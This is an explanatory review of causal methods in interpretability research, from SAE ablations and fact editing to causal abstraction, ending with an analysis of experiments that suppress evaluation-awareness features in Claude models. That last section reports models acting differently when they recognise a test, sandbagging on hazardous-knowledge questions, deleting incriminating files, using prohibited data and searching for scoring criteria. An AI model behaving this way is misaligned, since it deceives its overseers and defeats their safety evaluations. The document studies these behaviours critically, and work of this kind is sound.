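The experimenters applied the method to three types of SAE for one layer of Gemma-2-2B. Of the 239 features they selected for copying, rule-following and similar tasks, only 3 changed the logits in one consistent direction. Another 3 had effects that varied within a few directions, 74 had diffuse effects, and 159 fit none of these categories.

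Features selected for their role in representing a city's country had somewhat more regular effects. Among 10,632 that were active in enough contexts, 25 had effects in one consistent direction and about 19% had effects with some other low-dimensional pattern. These numbers depend on the thresholds for each category and come from one layer of one model.

A feature can have a consistent role even if ablating it has inconsistent effects on the output. For example, if a feature helps the model copy a word from the prompt, ablating it should affect different logits when the word changes. A researcher who ablated it only on prompts about apples might wrongly label it an "apple" feature. To recognise the common role, the researcher would have to measure the effect relative to the context, such as the change in the logit of whichever word the model should copy.

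### Where a fact is and where to edit it

Researchers sometimes try to confirm where a model stores information by editing that location and checking whether the model's behaviour changes as expected. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) found in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* that this check can be uninformative. They started from causal tracing, a method that locates information about a fact in a model's activations.

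In one example, GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, gives "Seattle" a probability of 0.923 as the location of the Space Needle. When experimenters add random noise to the tokens that name the building, the probability falls to 0.001. They then copy activations from the original run into the noisy run, usually from several neighbouring layers at once, and measure how much of the lost probability returns. If the probability rose to 0.462, the tracing effect would be (0.462 − 0.001)/(0.923 − 0.001) = 0.5.

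An editing method called ROME changes the weights of one MLP layer so that the model gives a new answer, such as a false location for a building. Its developers used average tracing results to choose layer 6 in GPT-J. Hase and colleagues compared tracing with editing for 652 individual facts. If facts are easiest to change where they are stored, edits to a layer should work best for the facts with the largest tracing effects there. At layer 6, the correlation between tracing effect and editing success was slightly negative, at −0.13, and at most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variance in editing success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to only 94.8%.

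That comparison left little variance for tracing to explain. ROME's average success was above 96% at every layer tested except the last, so nearly all the variance probably comes from the last layer being worse. Hase and colleagues also tried other editing methods and other goals, such as erasing a fact instead of replacing it. The choice of layer then explained only 58.5% of the variance on average, which left much more for tracing to explain, but tracing still explained at most another 3.2%.

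Hase and colleagues suggest that causal tracing fails to predict where editing works because an edit at one layer can override information from other layers. Suppose an early layer adds 4 to the logit of "Paris" and an edit to a late layer adds 10 to the logit of "Rome". The model will now answer "Rome", even though the edited layer played no part in storing "Paris". They conclude that tracing and editing measure different things. Tracing locates information in the activations, while editing shows where a change to the weights can alter the answer. Both results can therefore be correct even though one doesn't predict the other.

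Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, extended the argument from facts to truthfulness. Earlier researchers had used classifiers to find 16 attention heads, out of 1,024 in a 7-billion-parameter model, that seemed to represent whether an answer was true. Adding a simple vector at those heads made the model more truthful, and doing the same at random heads worked much less well. This advantage over a seemingly well-matched control often disappeared when Wang and Veitch trained the best possible edit for each set of heads. They then tried 24 random heads one at a time and found five, none of which had stood out in the classifier search, where editing any one of them worked as well as training all the layers.

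Each edit changed the model only through the chosen heads, but its strength could depend on the output of every head in the same layer, so the edits were less local than they sound. The result also applies less directly to ablation than to steering, because a trained edit can add new information, which setting a feature to zero can't do. It is still strong evidence that making a model truthful by editing a certain place doesn't show that the model stores truthfulness there.

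*Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reports more mixed results from two models that fill in missing words instead of writing from left to right. In LLaDA, causal tracing results and editing success were closely correlated across layers (0.98). In Dream, the correlation was only 0.33, because editing still worked in layers where tracing found little. The high figure for LLaDA doesn't contradict the result of Hase and colleagues, because their correlations compare facts within a layer, while these compare layers.

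Causal tracing can also be unstable. In a demonstration from *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026), it identified a different layer (16, 12 and 20) for each of three wordings of a question about where the Eiffel Tower is. *Human Interventions as Labels* (2026) used human corrections of AI agents to decide which parts of a model to edit. No low-compute measurement predicted whether editing those parts would work better than training the model to imitate the corrections.

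### When dependence is enough

Many researchers don't need to know the mechanism. If ablating a feature reliably reduces false answers, it may not matter to them whether the feature represents deception, style or something with no name. Joshi and colleagues discuss a similar 2025 proposal by Neel Nanda and others to judge interpretability methods by how well they perform on practical test tasks chosen to reflect an ultimate goal.

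The microprocessor is a simple case in which this defence works. Someone who only wants to stop Donkey Kong from starting can disable one of the transistors it needs, without knowing what the transistor does. This will work on every identical chip with the same copy of the game, but it may also stop other games that nobody tested.

A similar argument can justify using an ablation in a language model. Suppose researchers randomly sample 1,000 prompts from real users, and ablating a feature reduces the number of false answers from 40 to 10. The reduction will probably be similar on later prompts if they come from the same users, the model stays the same, and the researchers apply exactly the ablation they tested, with the same SAE and replacement value. Ordinary statistics support this prediction, but to justify using the ablation, the researchers also need to measure any side effects that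 matter.

Joshi and colleagues reply that success on a test task is informative only if it depends on something that also matters outside the test. They cite edits that fail when someone rephrases the question and SAE-based classifiers that fail on new kinds of data. This objection is weak for the random sample of real prompts, where the test and the use are the same. It matters more when conditions change, such as when developers train the model further or users look for prompts that get around the ablation. Joshi and colleagues believe causal theory can help predict such failures, but acknowledge that nobody has yet tested whether it can do so in advance.

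Ablations are hard to test on rare behaviours. If a model lies in 1 of every 100,000 conversations, a random sample of 1,000 will contain no lies about 99% of the time. Researchers then have to write prompts that make the model lie and test the ablation on those. The result carries over to real conversations only if the lies there depend on the feature in the same way. To argue that they do, researchers need evidence about how the model produces both kinds of lie.

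## Tests that can tell one mechanism from another

Suppose two small networks each take two numbers, a and b, and output the product of two internal values, h₁ × h₂. In Network 1, h₁ = a and h₂ = b, while in Network 2 the two values are swapped. Both networks output ab on every input, so we can't tell them apart by their outputs. Setting h₁ to zero doesn't help, because both then output 0.

An interchange intervention does distinguish them. The input in the table is a = 2 and b = 3. In the last row, h₁ instead takes the value it has on a second input, a = 5 and b = 7.

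| Intervention | Output of Network 1 | Output of Network 2 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2 × 3 = 6 | 3 × 2 = 6 |
| h₁ set to zero | 0 × 3 = 0 | 0 × 2 = 0 |
| h₁ taken from the second input | 5 × 3 = 15 | 7 × 2 = 14 |

Both interventions show that the output depends on h₁. The interchange also tests what h₁ carries, because each hypothesis predicts a different output. The output should be 15 (the new a times the old b) if h₁ carries a, and 14 (the old a times the new b) if h₁ carries b.

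This test works only if the hypotheses predict different outputs. If the second input were a = 4 and b = 6, for example, both networks would output 12. Setting h₁ to a constant such as 4 would also separate the networks, which would then output 12 and 8. But ablation studies usually report an average over many inputs, and if a and b have the same average, both networks have the same average output after this ablation.

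Copying the strength of a single SAE feature from a second prompt may only ablate that feature. In the Kobe Bryant example, the second prompt could be about Michael Jordan, who played in Chicago, Illinois. The California feature would probably be inactive on that prompt, so copying its strength would set it to zero, which is the same as zero ablation. To change the state from California to Illinois, the experimenter would also have to copy the strength of an Illinois feature. If the model then answered "Springfield", that would be much better evidence that these features represent the state than a drop in the logit of "Sacramento".

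### Causal abstraction

In *Causal Abstraction*, Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023) develop a general theory of this kind of comparison. A high-level account of a network is a list of variables and a rule for computing each one from the others. An alignment matches each variable to a part of the network and specifies which activations of that part correspond to each value of the variable. The account is accurate to the extent that intervening on a variable has the same result as intervening on the matching part of the network.

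Their main example is a task with two pairs of shapes. The answer is "true" if both pairs match or neither does, and "false" otherwise. A simple algorithm checks whether each pair matches, then compares the two results.

On the input (triangle, triangle, triangle, square), only the first pair matches, so the answer is "false". On (square, triangle, triangle, triangle), the first pair doesn't match. If the experimenter copies the first pair's result from the algorithm's run on the second input into its run on the first, neither pair counts as matching and the answer becomes "true". A network that follows the algorithm should also switch to "true" when the experimenter copies the activations aligned with that result.

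The interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such swaps on which the network and the algorithm give the same answer. With three shapes there are 81 possible inputs, so each intermediate result has 81 × 81 = 6,561 possible swaps. Geiger and colleagues built a small network by hand to follow the algorithm, and its answers matched the algorithm's on every swap. In a language model, researchers can test only a sample of the possible swaps.

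Two random shapes match a third of the time, so swapping the result for the first pair changes it in only 4/9 of cases, and the algorithm's answer stays the same in the other 5/9. If a network always gives the right answer, a group of neurons with no effect on the output would score about 56%, so the accuracy should be compared with that baseline.

Geiger and colleagues likewise describe an ablation study as a test of an account with only three variables, which are the input, the output, and a switch for whether the chosen part is intact or removed. For the two multiplying networks, the account is that the output is ab if h₁ is intact and 0 if it isn't, which is exactly true of both. The account has no variable for what h₁ carries, so the ablation can't contradict any claim about that. Geiger and colleagues conclude that ablation studies are meant to determine whether a model uses a concept,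 but don't characterise how the model uses it.

Matched controls, unrelated tasks and new prompts can make a three-variable account of a deception feature more credible, but the account still has no variable for what the feature encodes.

### Testing connections and whole hypotheses

An interchange intervention changes a value for every component that uses it, so it doesn't show which route carries the effect to the output. Path patching tests one connection at a time. The experimenter chooses a sender and a receiver, then runs the original input with the sender set to its value from a second input. The experimenter can hold other parts that could carry the change to the receiver at their original values. The experimenter records the receiver's new value, then runs the original input again with only the receiver set to that value.

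For example, suppose a sender s feeds two receivers, r₁ = 2s and r₂ = 3s, and the output is r₁ + r₂. When s is 1, the output is 5. Changing s to 4 for both receivers raises the output to 20. Patching only the path through r₁ gives 8 + 3 = 11, and patching only the path through r₂ gives 2 + 12 = 14. The path through r₁ therefore accounts for 6 of the increase of 15, and the path through r₂ accounts for 9.

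Path patching could help determine whether the model derives the state from the team, which the Kobe Bryant ablations left open. With SAEs at two layers, researchers could swap the team features in the earlier layer, measure how the state features in the later layer change, and then apply only that change. If the model derives the state from the team, the answer should move toward the capital of the new team's state. If it has stored a direct association between Bryant and California, swapping the team features should barely change the state features.

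Causal scrubbing tests all the parts of a hypothesis together. The hypothesis specifies which connections matter and what each part of the network represents. Working backwards through the network, the experimenter replaces nearly all of its values with values from other inputs. If the hypothesis treats a connection as irrelevant, the replacement comes from a random input. If it says that a part represents some variable, the replacement comes from a random input on which that variable has the same value. The score is the share of the model's performance that remains.

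If h₁ carries a and h₂ carries b, then on the input (2, 3) we can replace h₁ with its value from any input with a = 2, such as (2, 9), and h₂ with its value from any input with b = 3, such as (8, 3), without changing the output. Network 1 still outputs 2 × 3 = 6, but Network 2 outputs 9 × 8 = 72, so the hypothesis fails for Network 2.

Scrubbing is less able to reject hypotheses that claim too much. Suppose a researcher proposes that h₁ and h₂ each carry both numbers. The only input that agrees with (2, 3) on both numbers is (2, 3), so the replacement changes nothing and the hypothesis passes in both networks. Scrubbing is also limited, according to Geiger and colleagues, because it uses the hypothesis to choose the replacement inputs but never intervenes on the hypothesis to predict a new output. They therefore class it with ablation, as a test of a three-variable account. But scrubbing,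 unlike zeroing h₁, can reject a wrong claim about what h₁ carries, a difference this classification hides.

### Circuits made of SAE features

Marks and colleagues evaluated their subject–verb circuits for faithfulness and completeness, as well as for interpretability. Let m be the average of an output measure, such as the difference between the log-probabilities of two verb forms. For a circuit C, they computed

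faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

where m(C) is the score with everything outside the circuit mean-ablated, m(M) is the score of the full model, and m(∅) is the score with everything ablated. If these scores are 2.6, 4.0 and 0.5, the faithfulness is 2.1/3.5 = 0.6.

One test of completeness is to ablate the circuit and calculate the faithfulness of the rest of the network. The ideal result is 0, which means that nothing outside the circuit can do the task alone. This test can expose redundancy. If the output is max(a, b) and both values are 10, a circuit that contains only a has a faithfulness of 1 under zero ablation, but so does the rest of the network, because it still contains b.

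About 100 features and error terms explained most of the performance in Pythia-70M, and about 500 did in Gemma-2-2B. Explaining half the performance took around 1,500 neurons in Pythia-70M and 50,000 in Gemma-2-2B. The comparison is biased toward features because each error term is a whole vector and can contain anything the SAE missed, as Marks and colleagues acknowledge.

Marks and colleagues also scored only the later two thirds of each circuit, because features in early layers often respond to particular words, and the test sentences used different words from the sentences used to find the circuit. The scores are therefore no evidence about how the model reads the subject's number from the words. They also depend only on which features are in the circuit. The connections between features were drawn from gradient estimates, and a wrong connection would not lower the faithfulness score.

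Even a perfect score would not show what role each feature plays. In both multiplying networks, the circuit made of h₁ and h₂ has a faithfulness of 1, and nothing outside it can do the task.

### When several explanations pass

More than one explanation can pass even tests that examine intermediate values. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a network to compute XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network had only two hidden layers of three neurons each, so they could check every possible circuit.

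Eighty-five circuits computed XOR perfectly without the rest of the network. On average, each circuit's neurons could be consistently read as logic gates in about 536 ways. A search in the other direction, from two candidate algorithms to neurons that matched their intermediate steps, found 159 alignments with perfect interchange intervention accuracy, including some for each algorithm.

A single neuron can be read in two ways. For example, a neuron that adds its two binary inputs has a value of 0, 1 or 2. It is an OR gate if any value above 0.5 counts as "on", and an AND gate if only values above 1.5 do. The other neurons in the circuit rule out some combinations of readings, but often not all.

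Larger networks had more explanations. When Méloux and colleagues increased the size of each hidden layer from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000, and that of perfect alignments from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one alignment. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

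These counts overstate how much the explanations differ. A circuit and a larger one that contains it can count as two explanations, and so can the same algorithm in two overlapping sets of neurons. XOR also has only four possible inputs, apart from a little noise added in training, so the tests have few distinct cases for telling explanations apart. When Méloux and colleagues trained networks on several logic gates at once, the number of explanations fell, at least up to four gates.

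Language models perform many more tasks than the networks Méloux and colleagues studied, which might leave fewer explanations for each task, but they are also much larger, which might leave more. Méloux and colleagues accept that their results may not carry over to language models, but argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear in larger models needs to show why.

Méloux and colleagues also discuss whether an explanation has to be unique. On a pragmatic view, it doesn't, as long as it predicts the model's behaviour or helps people control it. Physicists, for instance, use two formulations of classical mechanics that posit different entities but make the same predictions. Preferring the simplest circuit still left more than one explanation in these experiments. For people who want a single explanation, Méloux and colleagues suggest stricter criteria, such as requiring it to cover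 all of the network's states and justify whatever it leaves out.

Many research questions can be answered without showing that only one mechanism fits the evidence. One well-chosen swap can settle whether h₁ carries a or b, or whether a model derives California from the Lakers, even if other hypotheses would also fit the result. Researchers go wrong when they treat a passed test as proof of one account without having tested any rival.

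### When the alignment does the work

An experimenter doesn't have to align variables with single neurons or SAE features. DAS applies a rotation, which is linear, to the activation and looks for variables along the new directions. Researchers could also transform the activation with a more flexible, nonlinear function, change a variable in the transformed space, and convert the result back into an activation.

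Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that any network can be aligned with any algorithm if there is no limit on the function that maps the network's activations to the algorithm's variables. The proof's main assumptions are that different inputs give different activations and that the network can reach every output.

The reason is roughly that a flexible enough function can work like a lookup table. It can identify the input from the activation, compute the value the algorithm would give each variable, and, when one of those values is changed, return an activation that leads to the required output. The researcher then attributes to the network a computation that the function performs.

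This happens in practice. Sutter and colleagues' flexible alignments reached 100% interchange intervention accuracy on the names task in language models with random weights. They also fitted the smallest Pythia models, which can't do the task. When Sutter and colleagues repeated earlier DAS experiments with more powerful functions, they no longer found, as the original experiments had, that the first layer was easiest to align.

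Allowing only linear alignments avoids the problem, as Sutter and colleagues agree, but it assumes that the model stores its variables along linear directions. They cite evidence that some models store some concepts in other ways, which a linear search would miss. Geiger and colleagues consider the linear assumption too restrictive to build into the theory and want researchers to treat the choice of units as a hypothesis to test. The result for random networks makes that hypothesis harder to test, because a sufficiently flexible choice of units will pass whatever the network does.

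As the Pythia models were trained, simpler alignments became enough for a perfect score. An alignment's complexity therefore seems to contain information about the network, but Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to trade complexity off against accuracy. Researchers can still run the same search on a network with random weights. If the search scores as well there, a high score on the trained network is no evidence for the algorithm. Makelov and colleagues ran a similar check by giving an MLP random weights.

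SAE features also limit researchers' freedom to fit a hypothesis, because researchers usually train the dictionary before choosing the hypothesis and can't adjust its directions to fit. They can still search thousands of features for a set that gives the right answers, which is why random dictionaries did surprisingly well at editing facts about cities. Testing the chosen set on new prompts removes some of this advantage, and so does running the same search on a random dictionary.

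### Stating the assumptions

Each of these tests supports a conclusion about mechanism only under certain conditions. Statisticians and economists use the term "identification assumptions" for the conditions under which evidence supports a causal claim. Lin and Liu argue in their May 2026 position paper, *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, that interpretability papers rarely state these assumptions.

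They list the assumptions behind interchange interventions as being that the circuit includes every causal route, that patching doesn't open a dormant route, and that the output measure captures the behaviour of interest. For SAEs, they list the assumptions that the dictionary recovers the model's own units, that features don't break down into smaller ones, that each feature stands for one concept, and that no important feature is missing. They cite a 2025 study in which about a third of the features in a larger SAE were absent from a smaller one.

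The main complaint is that researchers report a good score, such as high faithfulness or a large ablation effect, as if it established the causal claim. The score measures what changed after an intervention, but whether that change singles out one mechanism depends on the assumptions.

To find out how common this is, Lin and Liu audited two sets of papers.

| | Smaller audit | Larger audit |
|---|---|---|
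| Papers | 10 | 30 |
| Material coded | Abstract and main text | Title, abstract and publication details |
| Coders | 1 | 2 |
| Papers with a section on identification assumptions | 0 | 0 |
| Papers that use a score in place of stated assumptions | 5 fully, 3 partly | 19 to 26, depending on the coding rule |

The zero in the larger audit is much weaker evidence than it looks. The coders didn't read the main texts, and an abstract can't contain a section on assumptions, so the count was almost certain to be zero. The coders also often disagreed. Cohen's kappa for whether a paper disclosed its assumptions was only 0.26, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

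The smaller audit is more informative because the coder searched the main texts. Six of the ten papers discussed their assumptions to some extent, and none included a test that could have proved a key assumption false. But Lin and Liu chose the papers deliberately and acknowledge that they can't estimate from this sample how common the problem is. They also describe Anthropic's 2023 SAE study as a study of GPT-2, but it used a one-layer transformer. That mistake is worrying in an audit of only ten papers.

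Lin and Liu propose five requirements for papers. A paper should state in its abstract whether it makes a causal claim, name the strategy that supports the claim, and list its assumptions in a numbered section. For each core assumption, it should give a test, an analysis of what happens if the assumption is wrong, or a finding that would count against it. It should also explain how its conclusions would change if the key assumptions failed.

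They anticipate the objection that authors would fill such a section with boilerplate, and reply that reviewers should ask for real tests. They tell critics who see interpretability as engineering that the requirements apply only to papers that use causal language.

The requirements would be more useful if their assumptions depended more closely on the claim being made. Lin and Liu say that attributing causal effects to individual features is unjustified if the SAE's dictionary isn't the model's own. That is right for claims about the model's own units or steps, but not for claims about the measured effect of a particular edit.

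### A five-stage procedure

*From Correlation to Cause*, also from May 2026, proposes a standard order for feature studies:

1. State the hypotheses and the criteria for success before collecting data.
2. Extract candidate features.
3. Intervene on them to test whether they are necessary or sufficient.
4. Repeat the tests on new kinds of input.
5. Measure how well the features work as monitors in a realistic setting.

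The experimenter demonstrated the procedure on GPT-2 small and the names task, using an SAE with 1,024 features trained on 2,000 prompts from that task. The ten most selective features each responded to a different name. Ablating one of them lowered the logit difference, originally about 3.7, by an average of 0.67 when its name was the right answer, and had almost no effect on other prompts. With the top fifteen ablated together, the model was still correct on 98% of prompts. The experimenter concluded that the features contribute to the answer but aren't necessary, because the model has redundant pathways.

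This experiment is poor evidence for redundant pathways, though the model may well have them. Each prompt has only one right answer, so ablating ten features for ten names usually removes at most one that matters. If each ablation affected only its own name, the average fall over prompts for all 16 names would be 10/16 × 0.67, or about 0.42, which is close to the 0.39 measured for the top ten. A better test would remove several features that respond to the same name. The experimenter also didn't ablate matched control features.

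The most useful result came from the fourth stage, in which the experimenter reworded the prompts. The features were still strongly active, but the average effect of ablating them fell from 0.89 to 0.42 logits. A feature can therefore remain a good detector after its influence has weakened. The size of the drop is uncertain, because the paper gives the effect on the original wording as 0.67 in one place and 0.89 in another. The drop is about 37% if the first figure is right and 53% if the second is.

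The monitoring test in the fifth stage was too easy. Features perfectly separated prompts where a name was the right answer from prompts that didn't contain the name, but a text search for the name would do just as well.

Stating hypotheses in advance helps only if some result would count against them. The hypothesis for the third stage allowed for features that were necessary, contributed or had no effect, so any result would have fit it. Because this stage tests only for necessity or sufficiency, a feature can also pass without anyone comparing two explanations of what it does.

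An interchange intervention could distinguish two ways the model might use a name feature. Suppose the right answer is "Mary" and the experimenter replaces the Mary feature with a feature for "Jane", a name that isn't in the prompt. The Jane feature is set to the strength it has when "Jane" is the answer. If later layers turn the feature directly into a word, "Jane" should become more likely. If later attention heads use the feature to find a matching name in the prompt and copy it, "Jane" should gain little because there is no match to copy. Ablating the Mary feature would make "Mary" less likely in both cases.

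## Ablation evidence in safety claims about language models

Before releasing a model, AI companies test whether it will behave badly, often in invented scenarios that give it a motive and an opportunity to do harm. These tests are less informative if the model recognises them and behaves well for that reason. Researchers use the term "evaluation awareness" for stated or internal signs that a model treats its situation as a test. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Sonnet 4.5, a report on the model's pre-release testing, describes an attempt to suppress these signs inside the model and see how its behaviour changed.

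### Finding the directions

Anthropic had noticed that the model increasingly stated that it was in a test as training went on. It rarely took harmful actions when it said this. Discarding those answers would not solve the problem if the model could also recognise a test without mentioning it.

Anthropic trained an SAE on the model's middle layer to look for signs that the model recognised tests without saying so. It compared average feature strengths in an early training snapshot with those in the final model. Several features for fake or fictional content were among the ten that had grown most on the test scenarios. Anthropic chose four features to suppress and labelled them "fake or suspicious content", "fictional content and entities", "machine-generated text" and "rationalism and AI safety". It found six more by less systematic methods, such as looking at which features were active when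 the model mentioned a test.

Four other directions, for a total of 14, came from pairs of short prompts. For example, the researchers took the activation at the end of "The following is a fictional scenario" and subtracted the activation at the end of "The following is a real scenario".

### What happened when Anthropic suppressed them

The researchers subtracted one direction at a time, at every token position. They adjusted the strength by trial and error to get the largest visible effect without making the text incoherent, and used a classifier to remove garbled transcripts.

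In one scenario, the model works for a company that has been sharing confidential techniques with students. A compliance scan is about to uncover this, but the model could delete the files during a maintenance window without leaving a record. The table gives the results for this set of scenarios and two others.

| Scenarios | Unmodified model mentions a test | Misaligned actions, unmodified | Misaligned actions, one direction suppressed | Misaligned actions, Claude Sonnet 4 |
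|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic scenarios (100 prompts) | Over 80% | 0% | From 0% to 8–9%, depending on the direction | About 11% |
| Research sabotage (50 prompts) | 100% | 0% | At most a few percent | Over 40% |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% | – |

In the synthetic scenarios, suppressing any of the 14 directions made the model mention tests less often, but only some of these suppressions led to misaligned actions. An earlier snapshot of the model was more sensitive to suppression, and its rate of misaligned actions sometimes exceeded that of Claude Sonnet 4.

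*Balancing rigor and utility*, a forum post, describes this result as a rise from 0% to "a more realistic 8%" after subtracting "the evaluation-awareness vector". The card supports the 8% figure only for the most effective directions on one set of scenarios. Most directions gave either no misaligned actions or a rate of 1 to 5%. Choosing the largest of 14 results tends to overstate the effect, and 8 cases in 100 are compatible with a true rate from about 4% to 15%. Whether 8% is more realistic than 0% depends on why the rate rose.

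Anthropic also suppressed the directions during automated audits, in which another model leads the tested model through a long conversation. Suppressing either the "fake or suspicious content" feature or the direction for fictional versus real scenarios increased several kinds of concerning behaviour. In most of these cases the model went along with harmful instructions or leading scenarios, and it did not start to pursue harmful goals of its own.

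### The random controls

As a control, Anthropic repeated the experiment on the synthetic scenarios with ten random SAE features. Subtracting these features reduced mentions of a test by a smaller amount and produced no misaligned actions. This is good evidence that not every edit of this size makes the model misbehave. With only ten controls, the p-value for a single direction can't be lower than 1/11, or about 0.09, but the evidence is stronger if several directions each had a larger effect than every control.

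The random control features had the same length as the ten test-related features but were not matched to the four directions from prompt pairs, whose lengths varied. They may also have little to do with anything in the scenarios. A closer match would be features that also grew during training on these prompts but have no obvious link to testing. Anthropic's ranking includes several, such as features for business emails and document formatting.

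The choice of control may matter a great deal. According to the news site gentic.news, a replication on the open model GLM-5 found that directions from unrelated pairs of prompts changed the rate of blackmail as much as test-related directions did. This is a second-hand account of a different model, so it doesn't refute Anthropic's result. But it suggests that researchers should compare directions from prompt pairs with directions from unrelated prompt pairs, not only with random features.

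### Suppression is not ablation

Anthropic's experiments used steering, which subtracts the same amount on every token, whatever the feature's strength there:

h_new = h − s dⱼ

The edit is equivalent to changing the feature's strength from zⱼ to zⱼ − s. The table shows the result for three tokens when s is 6.

| Original strength | Strength after ablation | Strength after subtracting 6 |
|---|---|---|
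| 0 | 0 | −6 |
| 2 | 0 | −4 |
| 8 | 0 | 2 |

Ablation leaves the feature's activation on the first token unchanged, but steering lowers it to six units below its inactive level, a value the SAE's encoder cannot produce. On the third token, steering removes less of the feature than ablation does.

A negative strength may do more than remove a concept. If two features point in opposite directions, as some did in Bal's toy network, subtracting too much of one adds the other. This is partly intentional in Anthropic's experiment, where subtracting "fictional minus real" pushes the model towards treating the scenario as real. But such a direction has no obvious zero, so the researcher needs a reference level, such as the direction's average value in conversations with actual users.

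The experiment therefore shows that strong suppression of the features was sufficient to cause misaligned actions on a few prompts. It does not show that the features were necessary for good behaviour on those prompts, because the model might still have behaved well if the features had simply been absent. To test necessity, researchers could ablate the features, or set each one to its average level in real conversations, and then increase the suppression in steps. If misaligned actions appeared only when a feature's strength was well below zero, they would provide little evidence about what the feature does in the unmodified model.

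Even with the most effective directions, the model took no misaligned action on more than 90% of the synthetic prompts. Anthropic reasonably concludes that evaluation awareness accounts for only part of the model's good behaviour. But some of that awareness may have survived the edit, either because it was also represented in features that the researchers did not suppress or because later layers compensated.

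### Recognising a test or misjudging harm

The misaligned actions that did occur have two main explanations. One is that the model normally behaves well in these scenarios because it recognises a test, and the edit removed that recognition. Anthropic favours a mild version of this, in which recognising a test makes the model's ethical principles more salient. The other is that the edit also disturbed the model's judgement of what is harmful or believable. In that case, the unmodified model might behave just as well in a real situation as it does in the tests.

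The explanations make different predictions:

| Experiment | If recognising a test matters | If the edit disturbs judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Apply the edit to scenarios that the model already treats as real | Little change | More misaligned actions |
| Ask the edited model how harmful or plausible a described action is | Same ratings as before | Different ratings |
| Give the unmodified model equally tempting but more realistic scenarios | More misaligned actions | Few misaligned actions |

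Anthropic argues that its directions are unlikely to include ethical judgement, because the prompt pairs don't mention good or bad behaviour and the features don't seem to represent it. This is convincing for the pair about fictional and real scenarios, but less so for the "fake or suspicious content" feature, which makes the model more likely to write "fake", "fraud" and "suspicious". A model may need these ideas to notice wrongdoing at a company.

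One transcript suggests that the edit left at least some of the model's judgement intact. In an audit, the model's instructions prohibited it from using certain private data. With the "fake or suspicious content" feature suppressed, it used the data anyway, while writing that this violated the policy. The model could still identify the rule, although the edit may have reduced the rule's influence on its actions.

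The transcript about the incriminating files is harder to interpret. The unmodified model refused to delete them and did not mention a test. After the researchers suppressed the direction that distinguishes testing from conversation, the model deleted the files without discussing whether it should. Anthropic considers this suggestive evidence that the unmodified model was aware of the test without saying so, but says the edit may have degraded the model's reasoning.

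The financial-crimes scenarios are some evidence against a general loss of judgement, because suppression produced no misaligned actions there. The model also mentioned tests much less often in those scenarios, so the first explanation predicts little change. But the scenarios may not have tempted the model enough to produce misaligned actions under either explanation.

Anthropic also checked whether the features predict behaviour without any edit. It collected ten answers from the earlier snapshot to each of the 100 synthetic prompts. Among answers that did not mention a test, the strengths of the four original features predicted misaligned actions only slightly better than chance, and the prediction was weaker still when the features were measured on the prompt alone. This evidence avoids unnatural activations, but it is correlational and suggests that the features explain only a small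 part of the variation in behaviour.

A model whose deployment behaviour is known provides a cleaner test of the method. *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models to Act like They Are Deployed* describes a model trained to add type hints, which are optional labels in Python code, during evaluation but not during deployment. Steering against evaluation awareness made the model act as it does when deployed. A loss of moral judgement can't explain this result, because type hints have nothing to do with harm. The experiment shows that the method can work, but not that it worked this way in Claude Sonnet 4.5. Results may also differ between models. *Linear Control of Test Awareness Reveals Differential Compliance in Reasoning Models* (2025) reports that steering test awareness affects safety behaviour differently in different open models.

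### Deliberate underperformance in an open model

Evaluation awareness could also lead a model to hide a dangerous capability by answering badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues, 2025) studied sandbagging in Llama-3.3-70B, using 1,000 multiple-choice questions about hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and computer security. The model normally got 58.6% right, but only 15.6% when instructed to underperform.

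They then steered the underperforming model with 15 SAE features, one at a time and at four strengths. Five features concerned sandbagging, deception or testing, five concerned expertise or truthfulness, and five were unrelated controls. They defined recovery as the share of the lost accuracy that came back:

recovery = (accuracy with steering − 15.6) / (58.6 − 15.6)

The table converts their recovery rates back into accuracy.

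| Intervention | Recovery | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Best SAE feature | 25% | About 26% |
| Unrelated feature for Japanese emoticons | 21.8% | About 25% |
| Direction from a classifier for test prompts | Under 5% | Under 18% |
| Sentence in the prompt about being in deployment | 83% | About 51% |

The questions have four options, so random guessing would get 25% right. An edit that stopped the model from deliberately choosing wrong answers but left it guessing at random would therefore have a recovery rate of about 22%. The emoticon feature's recovery rate was almost exactly that, and the best feature's was barely higher. Nguyen and colleagues found that features for testing, sandbagging and multiple-choice answering usually had the highest recovery rates, but acknowledged that steering may only have added "more targeted noise".

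Nguyen and colleagues used unrelated features rather than random vectors as controls in their steering experiment. They did use random vectors to check their classifier for test prompts, which had an AUC of 0.816, compared with a near-chance 0.517 for the random vectors. The classifier's direction was good at detecting test prompts but almost useless for restoring accuracy. They suggest that the model does not rely on recognising test prompts when it underperforms, which would make sense here because it was instructed to underperform.

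### Internal analyses in later system cards

Anthropic's February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6 reports further tests of suppressing evaluation awareness, including during automated audits. According to *Anthropic Published Yudkowsky's Case*, a commentary on the card, misaligned behaviour increased, mainly as cooperation with misuse and with harmful system prompts (standing instructions from whoever deploys the model). This resembles the compliance seen in Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the two explanations above apply here too.

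Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, published in April, uses internal measurements more widely. During training, the researchers flagged transcripts in which a feature for a concept such as deception or unsafe behaviour was unusually strong. One feature, labelled "strategic manipulation", was active while the model searched a file system for the criteria that would determine its score. The flagged transcripts still needed review, because a feature could also be active when the model was only reading about the concept. Reviewing them removes false alarms but can't show how many cases the features missed.

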